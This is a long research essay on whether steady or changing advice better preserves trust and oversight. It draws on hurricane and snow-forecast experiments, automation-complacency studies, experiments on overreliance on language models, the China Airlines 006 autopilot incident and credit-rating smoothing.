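Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center act on the belief that changing advice loses people's trust. Experiments give that belief only partial support.

### Small steps at the Hurricane Center

During a storm, the National Hurricane Center issues a full forecast every six hours. Berg and Brown (2011), two of its forecasters, explain in their slides *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* that each official forecast strongly constrains the next. Forecasters normally move a storm's predicted track in small steps, because making a big change and then having to undo it, which they call "windshield wipering", can damage their credibility.

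The method worked for Hurricane Dennis in July 2005. The computer models first pointed to the western end of the Florida panhandle, then six hours later shifted sharply towards New Orleans. The forecasters moved the official track only as far as Alabama. Twelve hours after that, most of the models shifted back east, leaving the official track near the middle of the models' tracks and very close to the path Dennis took.

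With Hurricane Irene in August 2011, the same caution made the forecast lag behind the models. Three advisories in a row moved the track east, and the third still left it slightly west of the models' average. Nordhaus found the same pattern in economic forecasts. Two days later in Irene's course, the models' predicted track jumped offshore and came most of the way back within 12 hours, and caution helped again. Berg and Brown chose these storms as lessons, so the storms don't show how often caution helps.

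Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues (2024), in *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters*, report that the Center's official forecasts match or beat the best computer models in both accuracy and consistency. So forecasts can be both steady and accurate, but changing them only in small steps may still make them less accurate than they could be. The forecasters also combine many models, and according to Berg and Brown, combinations generally beat the individual models in them. A fairer test would compare the official forecasts with those the same people would have issued if they had ignored their previous ones. Zelinsky and colleagues also assume that the Center has to keep its forecasts continuous to maintain public confidence.

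### Testing the belief with snow forecasts

Holding back a change can also damage credibility. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, by the psychologists Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn, describes a case from October 2016. On a Wednesday, forecasters warned of historic winds in western Washington State that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but the forecasters did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics around the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn believe the forecasters delayed the downgrade to preserve trust, and may have lost trust by doing so.

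To compare the two risks, they gave 368 students a job much like the school official's. In each of 24 rounds, a student saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, then advised a school to close or stay open. The rule was to close for six inches or more. Students lost 2 points for closing and 6 for staying open in heavy snow, the same amounts as in the earlier example, and could turn leftover points into cash. After learning how much snow fell, the students rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

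The forecast changed by one or two inches between Monday and Tuesday in half of the main rounds. Tuesday's forecast was exactly right in half of the main rounds. In the other half, it was off by two inches and on the wrong side of the six-inch line.

This first experiment slightly favoured accuracy over consistency, because every error crossed the six-inch line but only half of the changes did. In the second experiment every change was two inches, and in the third every change also crossed the line. The table gives average trust, with Cohen's d, a standardised measure of how large a difference is, in brackets.

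| Experiment | Students analysed | Steady or changed forecast | Right or wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 3.21 or 3.07 (0.24) | 3.35 or 2.93 (0.79) |
| 2 | 162 | 3.32 or 3.12 (0.34) | 3.42 or 3.03 (0.69) |
| 3 | 158 | 3.40 or 3.05 (0.61) | 3.45 or 3.00 (0.79) |

Errors reduced trust more than changes did in every experiment, but the gap was much narrower in the third, where each change implied a different decision about the school. People may therefore mind a reversed recommendation more than a revised figure, which would favour steadying the recommendation but not the confidence figure.

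Trust did not keep falling as changes accumulated. Each forecast provider had a name and was either always steady or always changeable for six rounds, but trust drifted significantly in the expected direction in only one of 24 such blocks. Changes also had a smaller effect on trust before students knew the outcome (effect size d between 0.17 and 0.39).

### Whether to update or hold back

Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters are better off updating their forecasts. In their experiments, students trusted forecasts that changed and proved right more than forecasts that stayed the same and proved wrong. Average trust was 3.25 against 2.96 in the first experiment, 3.29 against 3.10 in the second and 3.21 against 3.11 in the third, where the difference could easily be chance.

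But a forecaster has to choose before knowing which forecast will prove right. The third experiment gives the averages needed to work out that choice:

| | Tuesday's forecast right | Tuesday's forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3.70 | 3.11 |
| Changed | 3.21 | 2.89 |

Suppose new evidence contradicts Monday's forecast, exactly one of the two forecasts is right, and the new one has probability q of being right. Then the average trust from each choice is

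- update: 3.21q + 2.89(1 − q)
- hold back: 3.11q + 3.70(1 − q)

Updating earns more trust only if q is above about 89%. The break-even point is lower in the other two experiments, at about 65% and 75% based on their averages. ECMWF's newest forecasts of air pressure two days ahead are more accurate than older ones about 85% of the time, so a forecaster who cared only about the next trust rating might sometimes hold back an update.

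Preserving trust is a poor reason to hold back updates. People who trust an outdated forecast make worse decisions, and the errors would eventually reduce their trust too. The experiments could not show this loss of trust, because steady and changed forecasts were right equally often. In practice, a forecaster who held back good updates would be wrong more often. Burgeno and Joslyn cite earlier work in which the loss of trust from errors lasted long after accuracy had improved.

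### What people learn from a change

The students evidently understood that the newer forecast replaced the older one. When the two forecasts differed, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimates by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by 0.04 to 0.13 inches.

They also became less certain. In the first experiment, the range of snowfall that would not surprise them was 3.53 inches wide after a change and 3.35 inches after a steady forecast. In the second, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed the school 23% of the time after a change but only 9% of the time otherwise. This caution saved points, because six inches fell after half of the four-inch forecasts. However, steady forecasts were just as risky, so a change did not indicate extra risk in this game, as it would in weather where unstable forecasts are less reliable.

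People handle two forecasts differently when they see them together. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn showed 349 students two providers' forecasts side by side. When the forecasts disagreed, the students' estimates were close to the average of the two, with slightly more weight on the higher one. The students also chose to close a school more often when the providers disagreed (63% of the time) than when they agreed (57%).

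Before the outcome was known, disagreement between the two providers reduced students' trust in a forecast from 3.11 to 2.95 and their confidence in their own decisions from 3.27 to 2.93. Afterwards, trust depended far more on accuracy, averaging 3.51 for forecasts that were right and 2.40 for those that were wrong. Students trusted a wrong forecast more if the other provider had disagreed with it (2.49 compared with 2.31). Su and colleagues suggest that the disagreement had prepared them for an error.

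### Real forecasts and stated probabilities

These experiments used invented forecasts with small changes. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, used forecasts from a real snowstorm that hit the eastern United States in February 2017. They analysed the answers of 398 students, who each made 130 decisions. Half the students saw only the predicted snowfall, and the other half also saw the probability of six inches or more.

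Showing students the probability increased their trust, which averaged 3.99 with the probability and 3.82 without it. Errors also reduced trust slightly less when students saw the probability. These students made better decisions too. Their odds of closing were 44 times higher when the probability was above the 33% threshold than when it was below, compared with 23 times higher for students who did not see the probability.

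In the first of the earlier experiments, half of the students also saw probabilities, with no detectable benefit. Those probabilities ranged from 30% to 60%, but six inches fell half the time whatever probability was shown. For the later study, the researchers adjusted the real probabilities until they were roughly calibrated. That may be why the probabilities helped in that study, although the studies differed in other ways too.

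Changes slightly increased trust, although Burgeno and Joslyn had predicted that they would reduce it. Each inch of change between the two forecasts improved the odds of a higher rating by about 8%, while each inch of error worsened them by about 15%. Burgeno and Joslyn offer several explanations. Only 31% of the changes crossed the six-inch line. Most were increases, and in 72% of those cases snowfall exceeded the second forecast, so anyone who expected the rise to continue was usually right. Large changes may also have led students to see the forecast as uncertain and its errors as more excusable.

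All the forecasts came from one storm, and its predicted snowfall mostly grew as it approached. The researchers reversed the order of 19 pairs of forecasts to get more decreases, but increases still outnumbered them. A storm that faded might have given the opposite result. The study is therefore stronger evidence that changes don't always reduce trust than that they generally raise it.

### When the advice itself changes

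The students saw changing forecasts, but they weren't given changing advice about whether to close the school. Burgeno and Joslyn warn in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* that people may tolerate changes in advice less well than changes in forecasts. They cite interviews with African Americans who did not leave New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina, which suggest that conflicting evacuation orders made the threat seem less serious. In the snow experiments, by contrast, changing forecasts made people more cautious. Residents of New Orleans had many other reasons for staying, so we can't tell from the interviews how much the conflicting orders mattered.

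Burgeno (2022), in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*, describes a case where an organisation kept its advice the same. In January 2020 the World Health Organization advised that face masks were of limited use to the general public. It still did not recommend them in April, despite growing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the coronavirus. Part of the aim was to save masks for health workers. Burgeno argues that by playing down the benefits of masks, the organisation exposed itself to later criticism as both inconsistent and inaccurate. It might have done better to say from the start that masks worked but were scarce.

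### Steadiness as a sign of skill

People have a sensible reason to trust steady advisers, because skilled people often give consistent answers. In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) tested how much people rely on consistency as a sign of skill. They asked 64 people to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts. The correct number was 233 both times, and everyone knew that the two texts had the same number. Another 32 people each chose one of two estimators for a further task and earned more if that person did it well. They could see only how far apart each estimator's two answers were.

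Three-quarters of participants chose the more consistent estimator. People whose answers differed by five or less had about a 70% chance of being chosen, compared with about 22% for those whose answers differed by more than 31.

The estimators expected this. Their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a separate group of 72 people who weren't up for selection. In that group, people with more consistent answers were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.43), so consistency was a useful sign. The link disappeared among the estimators who wanted to be chosen, where less skilled people could copy their first answer as easily as anyone else.

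Their steadiness is a case of manufactured stability, which comes from how advice is reported and not from the evidence or the adviser's ability. An AI vendor has the same incentive if customers judge its system by how little the figures change. Smoothing would then make good and bad systems look equally steady. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), the published version of the work, also reports that consistency is associated with skill and that people act consistently because others value it. However, the choosers in the experiment had only consistency to judge by, while a school official with a record of past forecasts and outcomes could judge accuracy directly.

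The desire to look consistent can also make advisers ignore good evidence. In another experiment in the 2011 paper, 54 people estimated the number of peas in a bowl and received the average guess of an earlier group, which was fairly close to the truth. Those who had already given the experimenter an estimate relied less on the average than those who had not, and earned less as a result. Hurricane forecasters may feel similar pressure because they publish a new forecast every six hours.

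### Expecting the next change

People may also read a change as the start of a trend. Hohle and Teigen (2019) describe this trend effect in *When probabilities change*. When a forecaster raises the probability of an event, people expect the next forecast to be higher still. The effect persisted when people thought about the reasons for the forecast.

In earlier experiments on the effect, Norwegian students read that a climate scientist had revised the probability of a certain temperature rise to 70%. When the earlier figure was 60%, they expected the next to be about 75%, and when it was 80%, they expected about 62%. The effect also appeared when the forecasts came from a computer model. In an American sample, 68% of those who read about a model's forecasts expected the change to continue, compared with 73% of those who read about a scientist's.

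These expectations are mistaken if the adviser is rational, but right if the vendor smooths the display. In the earlier example, the model's estimate jumped from 20% to 80%, and the smoothed figure rose only to 38%. An official who extrapolates as the students did, by about half of the last rise, will expect about 48% next, which is closer to the model's estimate than the displayed figure is but still far too low. Without smoothing, the same official would expect a figure above 80%.

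The snow experiments showed little sign of the effect. When the forecast had changed, only 4% to 12% of the students' estimates went beyond Tuesday's forecast in the direction of the change. However, the students were estimating how much snow would fall, while Hohle and Teigen studied what people expect a forecaster to predict next.

### Trust in machines that make mistakes

Research on automation has focused more on errors than on changes in advice. In two experiments from 1996, Muir and Moray had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and rate their trust in its automatic pumps. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it did not affect how well the plant ran. They concluded that trust depends at first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and finally on its predictability. If so, steady behaviour would matter most to experienced users.

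Later work did not reproduce that order. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes a replication with 12 students in which dependability, roughly whether people can count on the machine, was the best predictor of trust throughout. The type of failure had a relatively small effect on trust, which recovered once the machine ran without errors. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

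People do not always regain trust in an adviser when its advice improves. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify the main colour in a display over 300 trials, with recommendations from an automated aid. Trust fell in the group whose aid went from 100% to 50% reliability, but also in the group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. The research team writes in Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* that the second group never regained any trust. Trust did increase when reliability started at 70% and rose to 100%.

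Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using an automated aid only once it is reliable enough. Their results may differ from Lee's because their aid was wrong half the time at the start, while Lee's students saw occasional faults in a machine that otherwise worked. Either way, a snow vendor who launched a poor model and later replaced it with an excellent one could not assume that the official would trust the new one. Keeping the poor model's advice steady until then would not remove the errors that made the official distrust it.

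*One vs. Many* (2024), an early experiment with language models, came closer to testing changing advice. Lee, Son and colleagues gave people one or more AI-written answers to the same question, some of which contradicted each other. Contradictions made people think the AI was less capable but helped them understand the information better. Similarly, inconsistency in the early snow experiments reduced trust a little and made people more alert to uncertainty.

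### From snow forecasts to AI advice

The snow task is close to the school official's job, but the participants were students at one university, mostly about 19 years old, who played for a few dollars. Their age and education may matter less than they seem to, since Burgeno and Joslyn cite evidence that a broader population uses probabilities about as well as students do. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) brings the task closer to AI. In its two experiments, 208 and 163 people used automated snowfall predictions that were 70% or 90% reliable to decide whether to close a school. Short varied the reliability, the kind of error and whether people saw the raw data. The experiments are therefore useful for studying reliance on a machine, but they were not designed to compare steady predictions with changing ones.

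The students also saw only one change per storm, while the official's figure went up and down five times in a week. Hurricane forecasters fear repeated reversals most. Trust that falls only slightly after one change could still fall a lot after five.

AI advice can also change for a different reason than a weather forecast does. People know that Tuesday's forecast uses newer observations than Monday's, so they are right to give it most of the weight. An AI system's second answer may come from another run on the same evidence, in which case the average of the two is usually the best estimate. The students averaged forecasts they saw side by side but mostly discarded the earlier one when they saw them in sequence. If people treat AI answers the same way, an official who asks twice in one morning may discard a first answer that was as good as the second. Showing both answers together might prevent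 that.

The students learned within moments whether each forecast was right, and their trust depended mainly on that. Many people who take advice from AI systems learn whether it was right only months later, or never. They are in much the same position as the people in Falk and Zimmermann's experiment, who had to judge skill from consistency alone.

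## Whether steadier advice makes people check less

Trust ratings measure what people think of an adviser, but oversight depends on whether they check its advice. People tend to look for problems where they expect them, so an official whose snow system never seems to change its advice has little reason to call the road crew or look at the public forecast.

We can roughly estimate the harm from skipping checks with the earlier example, where closing the school counted as a loss of 2 and staying open in heavy snow as a loss of 6. A check that catches a wrong "open" therefore reduces the loss by 4. If the time and trouble of checking count as a loss of 0.1, the check is worth making whenever the chance of catching such a mistake is above 2.5%. Suppose the true chance is 10%, but the official takes the steady display as a sign of accuracy and puts it at 1%. The official will then skip the check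 and be worse off by 0.3 on average each time.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If the vendor steadies the figure by averaging ten runs, the advice is more accurate and needs a little less checking. Complacency becomes a risk when smoothing makes the advice look more reliable than it is.

### Constant and varying automation

The best-known evidence is a flight-simulator study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions in which they steered and managed the fuel by hand while software watched for system malfunctions. They had to catch any that the software missed. For some people, the software caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people whose software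 caught a constant share were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe an earlier version with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, which appeared as a pointer drifting off centre on one of four gauges. The software caught 14 of them at its high setting and 9 at its low one. After the first four blocks, people whose software alternated between the two settings noticed more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the rate stayed low for people whose software remained at one setting. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

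Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two malfunctions per block or seven. So a constant failure rate, even a high one, was apparently enough to make people relax. But the subgroups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

The researchers explained the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", which holds that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that each later encounter of the same kind strengthens that attitude. The data make some other explanations less likely. The two groups had been equally good at spotting malfunctions without the software, and they responded equally fast. The people with alternating software did not neglect their steering or fuel to watch the gauges.

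Paying less attention can cancel out a large improvement in software. Suppose a person works with the software that handles 9 malfunctions in 16 and catches 80% of the ones it misses. Together they deal with 91% of the malfunctions. A person who works with the software that handles 14 in 16, but catches only 30% of the ones it misses, also reaches 91%.

However, these experiments varied how reliable the software was, and the software stated no confidence. People with alternating software met a cluster of real failures in every other block, which gave them a reason to keep checking that the official doesn't get from a snow figure that changes because of random word choices. A heavily smoothed display resembles the constant condition only in looking much the same every day. The experiments therefore support letting people see real changes in how well a system is working, but they are weak evidence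 for leaving noise in its advice.

The effect also depended on how busy people were. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability was constant. An official who has nothing else to do may check a steady figure as carefully as a changing one, but an official who is also arranging buses and answering parents is more like the people in the simulator who had other tasks.

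### Pilots who could see the aid's confidence

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 landing approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated indication of its confidence.

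The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They judged the aid's accuracy more precisely, and they were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This last result matters most for oversight, because an overseer has to be willing to abandon a failing course of action.

Giving pilots only the overall reliability is like smoothing with a = 0, where the figure never moves from its starting value. In this experiment, pilots did worse with that fixed figure than with the updated display. But the updated display also gave them more information. They may have done better because they could tell from low confidence figures when to doubt the aid, and not because the changes kept them alert. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a third group whose figure moved just as much but at random. It would also need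 a group with a lightly smoothed display to show how much smoothing pilots can tolerate, since a setting of a = 0.7 might keep most of the benefit.

### Why training does little

The pilots in that study were instructors, yet they still needed the updated display. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that the bias affects teams as well as individuals, so having a second person in the school office does not guarantee a second check.

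The review traces both problems to attention, and a training course on the limits of AI does not give a busy official more of it. In the 1992 simulator experiment, for example, the experimenters told everyone that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but the constant group still did badly.

In a companion experiment in the same report, software took over one of three tasks in ten-minute blocks. The experimenters asked people to report any odd behavior by the software, such as letting a target drift or switching off a fuel pump late. People reported 50% of these lapses when the software steered, 40% when it monitored the gauges and 25% when it managed the fuel. Asking for reports after every block might have raised these rates, but the experimenters didn't want people to spend the whole time looking for lapses.

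According to the review, complacency and bias depend on the person, the situation and the automation. A vendor can do little about the official's temperament or workload, but it controls how the system behaves and what it displays.

### AI assistants with good and bad records

Unlike these older aids, language models can generate arguments for their advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that the models' conversational style, complex answers and versatility make overreliance harder to study.

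Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore a bad assistant. In the third of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then received an AI assistant's advice on five of them. The researchers chose which answer the assistant supported each time. On the first four questions, it supported either always the right answer or always the wrong one.

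On the fifth question, the assistant always supported a wrong answer after the student had given the right one with about 95% confidence. Students either talked with the assistant or saw only a one-line hint, and only some learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| Form of advice | Learned the correct answers? | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
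|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the correct answers relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong. Without that feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The second experiment gave the same result on questions where students were unsure of their answers. Without feedback, 90% of them adopted the assistant's answer when the assistant had always been right, and 89% did when it had always been wrong.

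Trust in these assistants seems to start high and fall only when people see evidence of errors. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, AI advisers persuaded people in 83% of disagreements on the first question. On the last question, an AI adviser with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

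The assistants discussed each question only once, so the experiments don't show how people respond when advice changes. But people learned little about an assistant's reliability when they never found out the correct answers. A sudden change in the advice may be one of the few signs of trouble such people get, and smoothing could remove it.

A vendor can't assume, though, that an official who notices a change will check it. Without feedback, students in the second experiment thought the always-wrong assistant erred more often than the always-right one (rated 4.0 and 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally readily.

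People are somewhat better at resisting false advice on subjects they know. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, which covered questions that students felt sure about, the assistant won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood, even without feedback. The form of the advice also matters. On the fifth question, conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, while one-line hints persuaded 17%. People may therefore find a bare snow figure easier to doubt than one that an assistant defends at length.

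### Contradictions that people can see

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how people react when an AI answer contradicts itself. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. One wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it included populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half.

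People's final answers agreed with a wrong AI answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, and 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself. Visible inconsistency therefore reduced overreliance, but people still usually accepted the wrong answer.

The result doesn't show that volatile advice would help. The contradictions arose naturally in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed in other ways. Noise affects right answers as well as wrong ones, but none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not measure how often one would lead people to reject good advice. People also saw both halves of each contradiction on one screen, while an official would have to remember Monday's figure to notice that Tuesday's was different.

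Some of Theta's answers included links to sources, which made checking easy, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask more. When a wrong answer had no links, 65% of people said they were likely to ask a follow-up question if it came without an explanation, and 28% if it came with one. If people hardly check advice, making it steadier can't reduce their checking by much.

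People's beliefs about AI also affect how they treat contradictions in its answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people short videos that described language models as machines, tools or companions. In the second of two studies, with 604 participants, those who saw the "machines" video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. The same unexplained jump in a snow forecast might make one official suspicious but not another.

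### Confidence labels that match the answers

A change in confidence is useful to an overseer only if it helps them tell good advice from bad. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People first answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten of the puzzles.

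Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when right answers were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low confidence, but by only two points when the labels were reversed. On the study's measures, reversed labels made automation bias about three times as strong (0.46 compared with 0.14) and the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, more than eleven times as strong (6.29 compared with 0.54). Everyone saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so some of these differences may come from the puzzles themselves.

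Smoothing can cause both kinds of mismatch. After the estimate jumps from 20% to 80%, the smoothed display shows 38%, and an official may dismiss a well-founded warning. After the estimate falls from 80% to 20%, the display shows 62%, and the official may act on a warning the system's estimate no longer supports.

Automation bias was weakest, at 0.07, when the label was "medium". This counts against the idea that people are less careful when a display stays in the middle. The vague label may have encouraged people to think for themselves, though only five puzzles had that label.

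### When too many changes make people stop looking

The main argument for smoothing here is that people also stop attending to a system that requires attention too often. False alarms are a common reason people neglect automation. When too many alerts turn out not to matter, people get into the habit of ignoring them, which is called alert fatigue. Monitoring is also tiring. Drivers who supervise a partly automated car miss more hazards when there is more to watch, and they get worse as the drive goes on.

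Suppose the snow system alerts the official whenever its figure moves by more than ten points in a day. Each run has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of five points. The table compares three ways of producing the daily figure.

| Daily figure | Chance of a false alert on a day with no new evidence | Chance of an alert on the day of a real 30-point jump |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 16% | Over 99% |
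| Average of ten runs | Less than 0.001% | Over 99% |
| One run with exponential smoothing (a = 0.3) | Less than 0.001% | 27% |

If a real jump of this size happens on one day in 50, only about one in nine of the single-run alerts reflects a real change. An official who learned to ignore them would be making an understandable mistake. Exponential smoothing removes the false alerts, but the display then moves only about nine points on the day of a real jump, so the official usually gets no alert. Averaging ten runs removes the false alerts and keeps the real ones.

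Alert fatigue is therefore a good reason to remove noise but not to delay real changes. It also seems to depend on more than the number of changes. In the 1992 simulator experiment, people supervised software whose reliability alternated for 100 minutes, and they did not tire of watching it. Their advantage over the group whose software had constant reliability grew as the session went on. But each failure they caught was real, and the gauge returned to normal as soon as they pressed the right key, so they could see that their attention was worthwhile.

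Frequent changes might still harm people who can't tell which ones matter. For example, the results from Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may reject good advice if noise lowers confidence when the advice is right. None of these experiments measured whether people check smoothed advice less often than unsmoothed advice. The case that smoothing causes complacency rests on combining their results, and it is strongest for busy people who seldom learn whether the advice was right.

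A vendor can also try to keep people involved without volatile advice. The snow system could ask the official for an estimate before showing its own, as Fregosi and colleagues did with their puzzles, so that a disagreement would stand out even if the system's figure had not changed all week. It could also have the official forecast alone now and then. In the companion experiment from 1992, people who took a task back after ten minutes of automation performed about as well as before, so short handovers need not hurt performance much. The experiment did not test whether such handovers make people better at catching the software's mistakes.

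## How smoothing hides real changes and how to detect it

An official who checks the snow system every morning can still be misled if the display omits important information. Smoothing delays news of a real change, makes the adviser look more certain or skilled than it is, and flattens the trend that would have prompted a closer look. There are documented cases of each problem in aviation and finance. However, outsiders can often detect smoothing and sometimes undo it.

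### An autopilot that held a failing aircraft level

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automatic control in industrial plants can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, so that nobody sees a trend until it is too late to control. Suppose a tank has a growing leak and an automatic valve keeps it full. The level gauge stays steady while the valve opens a little further every hour. The gauge gives the operator no warning until the valve is fully open and the level starts to drop.

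Something similar happened two years later, on 19 February 1985, aboard China Airlines Flight 006. The Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle. About a minute and a half later, the engine lost power completely. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what followed.

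With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots usually correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. For nearly three minutes the heading changed by only about four degrees, and the attitude indicator looked almost normal. The only signs of the problem were the falling airspeed and the control wheel, which eventually turned 22.9 degrees. The captain did not normally look at the wheel, and his hands were not on it.

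Three minutes and 40 seconds after the trouble began, the captain switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft had already rolled more than 45 degrees to the right, and he lost control. He regained control at 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but it put most of the blame on the captain for concentrating on the engine and the airspeed and neglecting his other instruments. The attitude instrument, right next to the airspeed dial he was watching, did show the roll during the last 20 seconds before he took over. By then, the autopilot had hidden the earlier signs and left him very little time to notice the roll.

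The autopilot smoothed the aircraft's movement rather than a report about it, but in both cases the useful information is in the size of the correction. For a smoothed snow forecast, the correction is the gap between the model's estimate and the displayed figure. When the estimate jumps from 20% to 80% and the display shows 38%, the official can't see the 42-point gap.

Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual movement and "fail obviously". Bainbridge thinks designers should not aim for computers that get worse gradually, because gradual decline is hard to spot, even though people often praise it in other systems.

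### What stable credit ratings cost

Credit-rating agencies smooth their advice on purpose. A rating grades how likely a borrower is to default, and some investment funds have to sell a bond when its rating falls below a certain grade. If the agency then reverses the downgrade, the fund has paid to sell a bond it may now want to buy back.

*Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (Moody's, 2006) compared the agency's credit ratings of 2,820 borrowers with ratings that a computer model derived largely from share prices. The market-based ratings changed 18 times for every change by Moody's. Over a typical year, 13.7% of the market-based ratings stayed the same, compared with just over 78% of Moody's ratings. The market-based ratings had an accuracy ratio of 84.6%, compared with just over 80% for Moody's. This ratio measures how well a ranking puts the borrowers that later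 default near the bottom, from 0% for a random order to 100% for a perfect one.

Those figures compare two different raters, so they don't isolate the effect of smoothing. Moody's therefore smoothed the market-based ratings too, letting each one change only when it was at least a set number of notches out of date. (A notch is one step on a scale of 21 grades.) With a threshold of five notches, the market-based ratings became about as stable as Moody's own ratings and slightly less accurate. So smoothing a single source of ratings to that level lowered its accuracy by roughly four or five points.

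Moody's also tried waiting until a gap had lasted several months, whatever its size. At any level of accuracy, this produced less stable ratings than waiting for a large gap. A snow vendor who plans to hold back every change until it has lasted a few days might do better to hold back only the small ones.

An average over thousands of borrowers can hide how badly smoothing fails in particular cases. Under the five-notch rule, a company can deteriorate by four notches with no change in its rating. Agencies aim to rate "through the cycle", which means ignoring changes they expect to be temporary. In *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher (2013) found that such ratings are more stable at first but then prone to "cliff effects", where the rating suddenly drops a long way, and that they predict defaults less well because the agency delays its changes. However, Kiff and Kisser (2018)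 call it an open empirical question whether keeping ratings stable reduces accuracy at all.

Credit rating agencies don't publish their exact rules for changing a rating, so Altman and Rijken (2005) inferred them in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness*. They built a model that predicts Standard & Poor's ratings from company accounts and share prices, then looked for the smoothing rule that best reproduced how the real ratings moved. Under the best-fitting rule, a rating changes only when it is more than 1.8 notches out of date, and the change closes only 70% of the gap for a downgrade or 60% for an upgrade.

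This rule makes rating changes predictable. Suppose a company's credit quality falls by five notches. The rating drops by only 3.5, which leaves it 1.5 notches too high but within the threshold. A further decline of just over 0.3 notches will trigger another downgrade, but an upgrade would need an improvement of more than 3.3. So anyone who knows the rule can tell that the next change is much more likely to be a downgrade. Altman and Rijken blame these partial adjustments for ratings' tendency to keep moving in the same direction.

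They say agencies keep ratings stable partly to protect their reputations. A quick reversal looks bad even when both changes were right, so an agency may wait until it is sure. It is less clear whether investors want this stability. In a 1998 survey they cite, 70% of investors wanted ratings to reflect recent changes in risk even if the agency would probably reverse the rating change within a year. Moody's heard the opposite in more than 35 meetings with investors, borrowers and regulators in 2002, and kept its ratings stable.

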